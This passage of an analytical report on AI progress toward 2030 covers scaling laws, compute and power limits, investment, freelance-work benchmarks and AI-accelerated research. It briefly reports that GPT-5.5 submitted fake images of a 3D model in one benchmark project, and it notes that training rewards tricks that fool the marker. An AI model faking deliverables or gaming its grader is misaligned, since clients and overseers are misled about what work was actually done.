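| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12, and the next lowers it by 0.06. People who argue that scaling still works and people who argue that its returns are diminishing can therefore both be right about the loss. They disagree about how much ability each further reduction brings.

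### Why better prediction need not mean more ability

The loss is an average over every token in the test text. A model can lower it by getting better at punctuation or common phrases, which hardly helps anyone. Getting better at the few tokens on which a proof or a program depends could matter a great deal but barely change the average.

Reasoning training adds a second complication because it can improve a model's capabilities with little change in its pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The best systems gain about 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If Lorica's scores are on that scale, the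 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how common such gains are. He predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the loss of the model it was built on. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35–75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' closed models, but it suggests that if pretraining stopped improving, progress would slow to roughly half speed rather than stop.

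The same distinction helps clarify the dispute over GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two 2025 releases that many people took as evidence that scaling was failing. GPT-4.5 was a very large model without reasoning training, while GPT-5 relied heavily on it. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's own figures, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

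GPT-5 was a poor test of whether larger pretraining runs improve models, because its pretraining had barely increased in scale. GPT-4.5 was a fair test, and the extra scale did improve its predictions. But people were disappointed by how little of that improvement they noticed in use, at a time when reasoning training offered larger gains for less money.

### Getting the same performance from less compute

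Developers also learn to use compute more efficiently. The study estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this has the same effect as increasing compute elevenfold each year with unchanged methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied where the efficiency comes from. They took one published model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

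Multiplied together, they make a 44-fold improvement in six years, or a halving about every 13 months, which is noticeably slower than a halving every eight months. The benchmarks and years differ, but model size may also explain part of the gap, since Patel and Han used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han similarly think better designs have been valuable mainly for making very large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory.

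If efficiency depends on scale in this way, the two sources of progress are less separate than readers might infer from the elevenfold figure. A developer that could no longer afford larger runs would also lose some algorithmic gains that appear only in larger runs.

### What could limit training runs by 2030

Hobbs and colleagues take their outlook for compute from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 report by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times larger than the run that trained GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

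Compute that grows fourfold each year increases 10,000-fold in about 6.6 years (4^6.64 ≈ 10,000). Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach that level in late 2029. On the same trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 180 times GPT-4's compute, so most of the increase would still be to come.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow.

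| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the system | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Power is the tightest limit. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 6 gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. The power used for the largest runs grew 2.3-fold a year from 2011 to 2025, more slowly than compute because chips became more efficient and runs became longer. A contributor to the forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the first 1-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company to be complete in 2026, including OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas.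 If one run used a whole campus of that size at the end of 2026 and power kept growing at the same rate, the largest runs would reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029. The trend is therefore on schedule, but a 6-gigawatt run would need several such campuses working together or a much larger one.

Electricity grids would have to grow to match. Hobbs and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will account for a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030, after decades in which demand there hardly rose. Local opposition can also delay a site. One project in Chile stopped temporarily over its water use, though newer designs need no fresh supply.

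According to the 2024 report, the bottlenecks for chips were likely to be the packaging that joins processors to memory and the supply of the fast memory itself. Which limit comes first depends on the country. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

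The data limit looks tighter once one considers how companies now train models. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 800 trillion tokens, and Sevilla and colleagues expected between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion to be available, including images, audio and video. But companies train smaller models, which cost less to run, on far more text than the rule suggests. Patel and Han put the ratio of tokens to parameters at up to 100 times the usual one. At that extreme, the same run would need about 8,000 trillion tokens, 20 times the lower end of the range.

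AI-written text could fill the gap. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, but have no particular reason to expect it to fail. If it did, they think the main source of pretraining progress would stall, because nobody can produce another internet's worth of text and filtering a fixed amount of text has limited benefit.

The last limit in the table is the time signals take to travel. For each update of a model's parameters, a calculation must pass through every layer in order and between thousands of chips. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text adds little, so they have to make more updates one after another. The resulting delay would start to matter only for training runs at least fifteen times larger than the 10,000-fold target.

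### Did growth in reasoning training slow in 2026?

The study's forecast that compute for reasoning training would stop growing tenfold a year in 2026 follows from arithmetic. If that compute grows tenfold a year while total compute grows fourfold, its share of the total is multiplied by 2.5 each year. A developer that starts at 4% reaches 10% after one year, 25% after two and about 63% after three. A fourth year of such growth is impossible because the share would exceed 100%.

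Companies do not routinely publish how they divide their compute, so the forecast is hard to check directly. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the compute used for reasoning training had almost caught up with pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. If the split was even, reasoning training's share could keep growing at the old rate for only another nine months. In that case, the forecast was almost mathematically certain for xAI at least, unless the company kept shrinking pretraining to make room.

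The contributor concluded that recent rapid growth in task length was a one-time effect, worth less than a year of progress at the older rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the idea of a one-time effect. Progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time developers began scaling up reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on work under such tight restrictions.

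The expected slowdown in ability has not appeared. METR still found exponential improvement on some capabilities in November 2026. One likely reason is that pretraining began to improve again that year.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to argue that companies should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety limits. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models fell below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. By the formula above, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be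 about 50%.

Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration, starting in February 2026, in the losses of 13 models. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model. The result depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, the Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

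Steady scaling could not have produced such a bend. In the worked example above, each fourfold increase in compute reduces the loss, but the reduction is about a fifth smaller each time, so a developer that scales steadily should improve more slowly every year. OpenAI must have increased its compute unusually fast, found much better data or methods, or caught up after an earlier setback.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that the bend reflects OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend coincides with the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI then had new chips available, and the five or six months before GPT-6.2 left time for one or more larger training runs.

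The losses fit this account well. They fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hardly changed for almost three years except with GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply. From late 2022 to late 2026, they fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, which is more than twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one. If OpenAI was catching up, that average is a better guide to the coming years than either rate alone.

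Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's model losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks these losses also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling beforehand while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies use different test texts, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

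There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov found that losses on code, web pages and other text rise and fall together in open models, so the choice of text made little difference to his results. This supports the measure in general, but it can't rule out that one company shifted towards code in 2026.

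Two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, also show no bend in early 2026. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest in a research note of 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, meaning longer working before an answer. They hypothesise that OpenAI may have improved mainly in that respect until 2025 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, which would leave the overall trend fairly smooth. If this is right, 2026 is a good example of what the Progress Continues scenario requires, with one source of gains taking over as another weakens.

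### Whether the money will last

The cost of the compute used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, according to Hobbs and colleagues. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. If costs keep growing at the same rate, a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would cost roughly $90 billion in late 2029. Very few companies could pay that, and none would without expecting large revenues from the result.

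Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta currently plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. A single $90 billion training run would take about an eighth of the 2026 budget, which also has to pay for serving customers and ordinary cloud computing.

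Growth in total investment has to slow before 2030, even if AI is a commercial success. Another four years of 80% growth would bring the four companies' annual spending to almost $8 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of the present American economy. Training runs could still keep growing for a time if they took a larger share of total investment.

Some of the strain already shows in the companies' accounts. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future commitments by those four companies and Oracle. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. They can borrow to cover the difference, but the build-out then depends on lenders as well as on their own profits.

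The laboratories' revenue is growing very fast from a smaller base. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Its quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, and it had an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, equal to thirteen years of its revenue at the current level.

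These figures support both sides. Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term contracts for compute, a problem that comes from having more demand than it had planned for. But commitments of thirteen times annual revenue make sense only if revenue keeps multiplying, and other companies rely on such commitments when they build data centres. If growth fell to an ordinary rate, the cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders that had counted on the money would face shortfalls too.

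### Telling a technical stall from a financial one

If technical limits caused a stall, training runs would still use about four times as much compute each year, but the loss would fall by less than the scaling laws predict, at several companies and on several kinds of text. Scores at a fixed loss, which rose by 6.9 points a year among Ivanov's open models, would also level off. If those scores kept rising, flat losses would mean only that progress had moved elsewhere, as it did at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025.

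If progress stalled because developers lost funding, additional computing power would still improve models as much as before, but developers would stop buying more of it. The first signs would be cancelled leases, cuts to planned capital spending and falling rents for chips, while results from smaller training runs would keep improving on schedule. An electricity shortage would also stop training runs from growing, but in that case chips would sit idle while customers and investors still wanted more computing power.

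Technical and financial trouble can each cause the other, so the order of events matters. Disappointing models drive investors away, and a developer short of money may release disappointing models. If results on training loss and benchmarks weakened months before the spending cuts, the cause was probably technical.

A loss of funding would probably slow progress before stopping it. Companies would still have the data centres they had already built, and if efficiency kept improving 2.8-fold a year on a fixed stock of chips, effective compute would still grow at a little over 40% of its former pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. That looks more like Progress Slows than Progress Stalls. Progress would plateau only if the efficiency gains also ended, either because companies had dismissed the researchers who find them or because the remaining ideas worked only in larger runs that nobody would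 pay for.

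## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work

Progress Slows could occur even with continued funding for larger training runs, if those runs improve little besides mathematics and programming. Hobbs and colleagues observe that gains from reasoning training appear to generalise less well than those from pretraining. Their case for Progress Slows assumes that reasoning training produces brittle skills that fail on other kinds of problem, while their case for Progress Continues assumes that the skills carry over reasonably well. Progress Accelerates requires almost complete carry-over, as well as continual learning and easy social interaction, which may need separate methods.

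By October 2025, the OECD had found that AI systems barely learned from use, often lost track of what they were doing on long tasks, struggled with problems unlike their training data, and could guide robots reliably only in controlled settings. Some of these findings now look badly out of date, and others may still be true.

### Why a reliable check matters

In a common form of reasoning training, a model attempts the same problem many times and a program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure subtracts the average mark from each attempt's mark to get a weight. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The procedure then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the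 model learns nothing from that problem.

A developer needs a great many marks to train a model, so they must be easy to produce. They must also be correct, because training reinforces whatever earns a good mark, including tricks that fool the marker. A computer can quickly check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, but nobody can mark a research plan that way, because its value may take years to emerge.

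A second AI model could do the marking instead. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, tried this on freelance projects, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's article *AI打工大排行* (2026). The AI marker, which had been calibrated on older models, ranked newer ones in roughly the right order but overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about threefold and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. Human reviewers accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, so the AI marker would have passed almost 19%. Even if those passes included every acceptable project, nearly two-thirds of them were wrong, and training on them would mostly have rewarded bad work. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

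Developers can also collect ratings from people, but these reflect a model's manner as well as its competence. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests, yet users of a popular comparison site did not prefer it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that these users may have missed GPT-4o's warmer tone.

### New mathematics

AI systems solved 2% of FrontierMath in 2024 and about 20% in 2025. FrontierMath is a set of university-level problems that mathematicians wrote to require real insight. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had defeated specialists for decades, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

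The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of products of the table's entries, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, while the permanent adds them all. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 table in fewer than a million arithmetic steps. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions in Lean.

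In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month.

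A 9% success rate is remarkable in mathematics because proof checkers and referees can pick out the successes, and the failures waste only compute. A consultant whose advice was sound 9% of the time would be useless to a client who could not tell which advice was sound. Being able to check answers therefore helps both when a developer trains the model and when someone uses it.

The study found that AI systems struggled with novel problems, and Hobbs and colleagues suggested that this was because the systems rely on statistical associations in their training data. But no training data contained a proof that VP ≠ VNP, so novelty alone no longer seems to be the obstacle, at least where answers can be checked.

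Results on simpler puzzles are similar. As evidence that AI is weak on novel problems, the OECD cited work by François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, and his colleagues. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better on the first two sets of these puzzles, even though the testers did not let it write out any working. But each ARC puzzle has a right answer too, so the improvement is little evidence of progress on novel problems that lack one.

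### Whole freelance projects

Much paid work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a research plan. No program can grade it, but a client can look at the result and decide whether to pay. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 such projects, collected from 358 verified freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and all 240 together were worth over $144,000.

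An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose by about 14 percentage points in the nine months to July and by about 25 in the next four months.

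Better models don't account for all of this improvement. 新智元 reports that in the July round, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it passed or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also beat every earlier system on the smaller budget, so Fable 5's larger budget can't explain the whole improvement. US export controls also interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, though it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

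On this index, unlike in programming, the time a project takes a person does not predict how hard it is for AI. A system that can write a large program may fail to make a short animation. Time horizons therefore transfer poorly to this kind of work, and forecasts might be better if they considered what software a project needs and how easily the agent can inspect its own output.

According to the study, expert graders in 2025 found the leading system's output as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time on precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations. At about the same date, the best agent managed 2.5% of the freelance projects, and none passed 40% until November 2026. The two tests use different tasks and standards, but the comparison suggests that AI gets good at whole projects about a year after it gets good at well-specified pieces of work.

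Epoch AI tried something similar with jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. When one of its researchers tried to hand over his work in February, AI failed every task. By October, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later test, including those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

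A research plan that meets 65% of the criteria may save less than 65% of the work. Someone still has to find out which criteria it misses and fix the plan, which may take a large part of the time needed to write it from scratch.

### Judgement

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A good design requires a sense of which abilities matter, what a test would reveal about them and how a model might cheat. The staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

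Models also improved on the evaluation-design task. A year earlier METR rated them "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a respectable attempt meets METR's bar, but a busy researcher would adopt only a better design.

There is little evidence either way. METR has only a few such tasks, and its own staff judged the designs, so their tastes may have influenced the result. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Unlike a doubling time, a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" also gives no rate to extrapolate.

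The philosophy task may matter more than it seems to, because scoring an argument is the same kind of work as marking a freelance project or a research plan, and AI did worse than people at both of the marking jobs researchers tested. Hobbs and colleagues reported a similar weakness in 2025, when AI systems produced plenty of original ideas in standard creativity tests but were worse than people at recognising which ideas were original. If models learned to mark such work as well as experts do, developers could use them to supply the missing rewards, and reasoning training could spread well beyond mathematics and code. Models may therefore need to get better at judging this work before they can improve quickly at doing it.

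In a predeployment evaluation, METR (2026) found Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did so well at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the freelance projects, so a model with a large advantage on checkable work also did unusually well on work that only people can grade.

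At Anthropic, AI does much of the work, but people have to judge it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers were giving more weight to autonomy and judgement and less to technical expertise. This shift could mean that AI's judgement is still too weak to rely on, or merely that a company wants a person to answer for its decisions.

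### Long tasks and memory

Agents' tendency to lose track of their task has diminished more than any other weakness on the study's list, at least in software. Faisal cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Outside software, having a separate agent check the work seems to help. The Center for AI Safety believes that extra budget improved the work in the Remote Labor Index because of the second agent. That agent can catch a missing file or a misread brief, though it is too lenient to be the final judge.

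Continual learning is harder to assess. All the workarounds had weaknesses in 2025. Some systems could process about eight novels' worth of text at once, but they gave too much weight to recent or prominent passages. People normally had to start and direct retraining, and editing a single fact in a model could have hard-to-find side effects elsewhere.

The evidence from 2026 is thin and mostly indirect. AI agents have completed software projects that would take a person weeks or months, so notes and long contexts can evidently keep work of that length coherent. The Progress Continues scenario also relies partly on frequent retraining, and developers do release new versions quickly. The Center for AI Safety published its results for Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

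None of this shows that an agent keeps a firm's accounts better after six months than on its first day. The Remote Labor Index can't measure such improvement either, because each project is a separate commission with its own brief. To measure learning on the job, researchers could give an agent a hundred similar tasks in an unfamiliar workplace, with feedback after each, and compare its results on the last twenty with those of an identical agent without that experience. If the experienced agent did much better, that would be evidence for level 4 on the OECD's memory scale, which Progress Continues requires. If it did hardly any better, the Forgetful AI variant would look more plausible, however good the agent's first attempt was.

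The experts the OECD interviewed were unsure whether extending existing methods could close this gap. A workaround might be enough for most jobs, since employers may not care whether an assistant remembers a customer through its parameters or a well-kept file. It would work less well for skills that are hard to write down, such as recognizing when a particular client says yes but means no.

### Social and physical work

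In 2025, AI systems did well on social tests with a fixed format. In short text conversations, GPT-4.5 convinced people it was human more often than actual humans did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat people at identifying what someone in a video was thinking or feeling. But GPT-4 scored worse than chance when researchers slightly altered standard tests of working out what others believe. AI systems were also poor at remembering people, keeping a stable identity and adapting to local customs.

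The forum post on GPT-6 Astra lists one social test, the Sally-Anne test, among the tasks on which the model did much better. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the model must keep Sally's belief separate from the facts. The test is short, written and has one right answer, so a better score is weak evidence about social ability in meetings, negotiations or classrooms. The evidence on social ability is therefore among the weakest, although this ability most separates the Progress Continues scenario from Progress Accelerates.

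Robots are also held back by how few attempts they can make, even though success at a physical task is often easy to check. A camera can show, for example, whether a plate is in the rack. But while a language model can try a thousand proofs in parallel, a robot arm works at the speed of its motors, wears out and breaks plates. Simulation allows many more attempts, but skills learned that way transfer poorly to cluttered rooms. By October 2025, specialised robots could play table tennis at an intermediate human level and handle structured jobs in factories, warehouses and laboratories. General-purpose robots still lacked dexterity and performed poorly when their surroundings changed.

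There has also been much less evidence since then for robots than for software, and none of the 2026 tests described above includes physical work. Erdil forecast that robots would fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027, which suggests that even people who expect rapid progress thought robots were still slower than people at a common household chore. Folding laundry is a single task, while Progress Continues requires level 3 for robotic intelligence, which includes loosely defined jobs alongside people and with unfamiliar objects.

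Cheaper parts could change this by letting more laboratories collect data, and models that combine vision with language already help robots interpret what they see. But these improvements in robotics would not come from training on proofs and programs. A breakthrough in physical work could also happen without any improvement in judgement, and judgement could just as easily improve without a breakthrough in physical work.

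### Are the gaps closing late, or are they of a different kind?

This evidence may mean that AI improves first at work that is easy to check and later at other work. The freelance results support this, as do the rise from total failure to 65% at Epoch AI and the better evaluation designs at METR. The order of progress also fits, since AI has done best at work that a program can check, made large gains on work that a client can check quickly, and only just reached METR's standard on work that takes an expert to assess.

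If the delay is only a year or two, it matters little to the choice between scenarios for 2030. AI would reach the broad abilities of the Progress Continues scenario somewhat later than the mathematical ones, but still comfortably before 2030.

Alternatively, the remaining work may need something that current training does not supply. Some of the OECD's experts argued that in open-ended, interactive work errors compound and much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. Naam finds that the length of tasks AI handled inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. According to Faisal, the ratio of predicted to actual task length roughly tripled from June to November, whereas it would have stayed about the same if growth had been steadily exponential and the delay constant. Part of that increase may come from how the benchmark figure was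 converted.

The first interpretation now has much better support for digital work that a client can recognise as good, because a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier. The evidence on expert judgement is too sparse to favour either interpretation, and there is almost none on learning on the job. Neither interpretation fits physical work well, because it depends so much on the supply of data.

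Even the freelance results do not prove that skills carry over from checkable tasks. Pretraining also improved in 2026, and developers may have trained their models directly on design, animation and office work. Either could have raised the scores on its own. If skills do carry over, forecasters can expect more training on proofs and programs to keep improving other work. Otherwise, developers will have to train each skill separately, and progress will depend on how quickly they can find reliable ways to mark each one. It will probably be slowest where marking is hardest.

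A developer could test this by taking one pretrained model and giving copies of it increasing amounts of reasoning training on mathematics and code alone. Experts would then grade research plans, designs and advice from each copy and from people, without knowing the source of each. If the grades rose along with the mathematics scores, the skills would be carrying over, and the gaps in other work would be closing, but later. If the grades stayed flat while the mathematics scores rose, delay would not explain the gaps.

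Outsiders cannot run that experiment, but METR can repeat its evaluation-design task and judge the results to the same standard. If the late-closing view is right, METR will within a year or two adopt AI-designed evaluations about as often as ones designed by its own researchers. If models were by then completing month-long programming projects and proving new theorems, but METR still found none of their evaluations worth using, Progress Slows would remain a serious possibility for much professional work.

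## Whether AI speeds up AI research

Programs can check some of the work in AI research, for example by timing a training script or scoring a finished model, but deciding which idea deserves a month of a data centre's time takes expert judgement. If AI takes over enough of this work, advances in AI could speed up further advances. That possibility is the main difference between the Progress Accelerates and Progress Continues scenarios.

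An AI system helps its developers write code, run experiments and find better algorithms. The developers use the results to build the next system, which is better at the same work. Hobbs and colleagues describe this loop as a core part of developers' strategy. Each cycle takes months, because researchers get many of the gains only once a new model has finished training.

### When the loop would feed itself

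Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. An algorithm that halves the compute a model needs lets those chips run twice as many copies of it, so the AI workforce doubles. If the next halving requires d times as much research as the last one, then:

time for the next halving = (d/2) × time for the last halving

If d is below 2, each halving comes sooner than the one before and progress accelerates. If d is exactly 2, the pace stays constant. If d is above 2, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the loop fades out.

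Computer chips give a rough estimate of d. Bloom and his fellow economists found that the number of researchers needed per doubling rose 18-fold. Spread over about twenty doublings, that is an increase of about 15% each time, or a d of 1.15. With that value, each halving would take less than 60% as long as the one before, and an infinite series of halvings would take less than two and a half times as long as the first.

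Something would obviously stop this, most likely the limited supply of chips, which the model leaves out. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on, so twice as many researchers sharing the same chips would do less than twice as much research. If doubling the workforce made research 1.4 times faster, progress would accelerate only if d were below 1.4.

Better algorithms may also be harder to find than better chips, especially if researchers have already found the obvious ones. If an algorithm's benefits appear only in very large training runs, testing it will remain expensive however many capable AI researchers are available.

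But AI can also ease the compute limit. If it rewrites a training script to run twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This work is also easy to check, so AI should be strongest at it.

### A worked bottleneck

Long before AI research becomes fully automatic, some parts of it will go much faster while others stay as they are. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by:

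speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes only half of the work ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, which is only about 1.8 times faster.

| Share of work AI leaves untouched | Rest 2× faster | Rest 10× faster | Rest 100× faster | Upper limit |
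|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The share of work that AI leaves untouched has little effect on the overall speedup when AI is only twice as fast as people, but almost entirely determines that speedup when AI is a hundred times as fast. The bottleneck also becomes easier to see over time, because the untouched work takes up 71% of the schedule in the 28-day project, up from 20%.

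The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. If chips were scarce and thinking was plentiful, researchers would think longer about each experiment, run fewer of them and try more ideas on small models first. This could raise the limits in the table but could not remove them.

### Trials of coding assistants

Outsiders have studied programming more than any other part of AI research. Hobbs and colleagues cite three sets of results from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI or on which tasks.

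Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. In a separate trial, an assistant cut the time a task took by 30%, and the code was at least as good and as easy to maintain as code written without it. But in a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on jobs with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The developers listed jobs from software projects they already worked on, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for.

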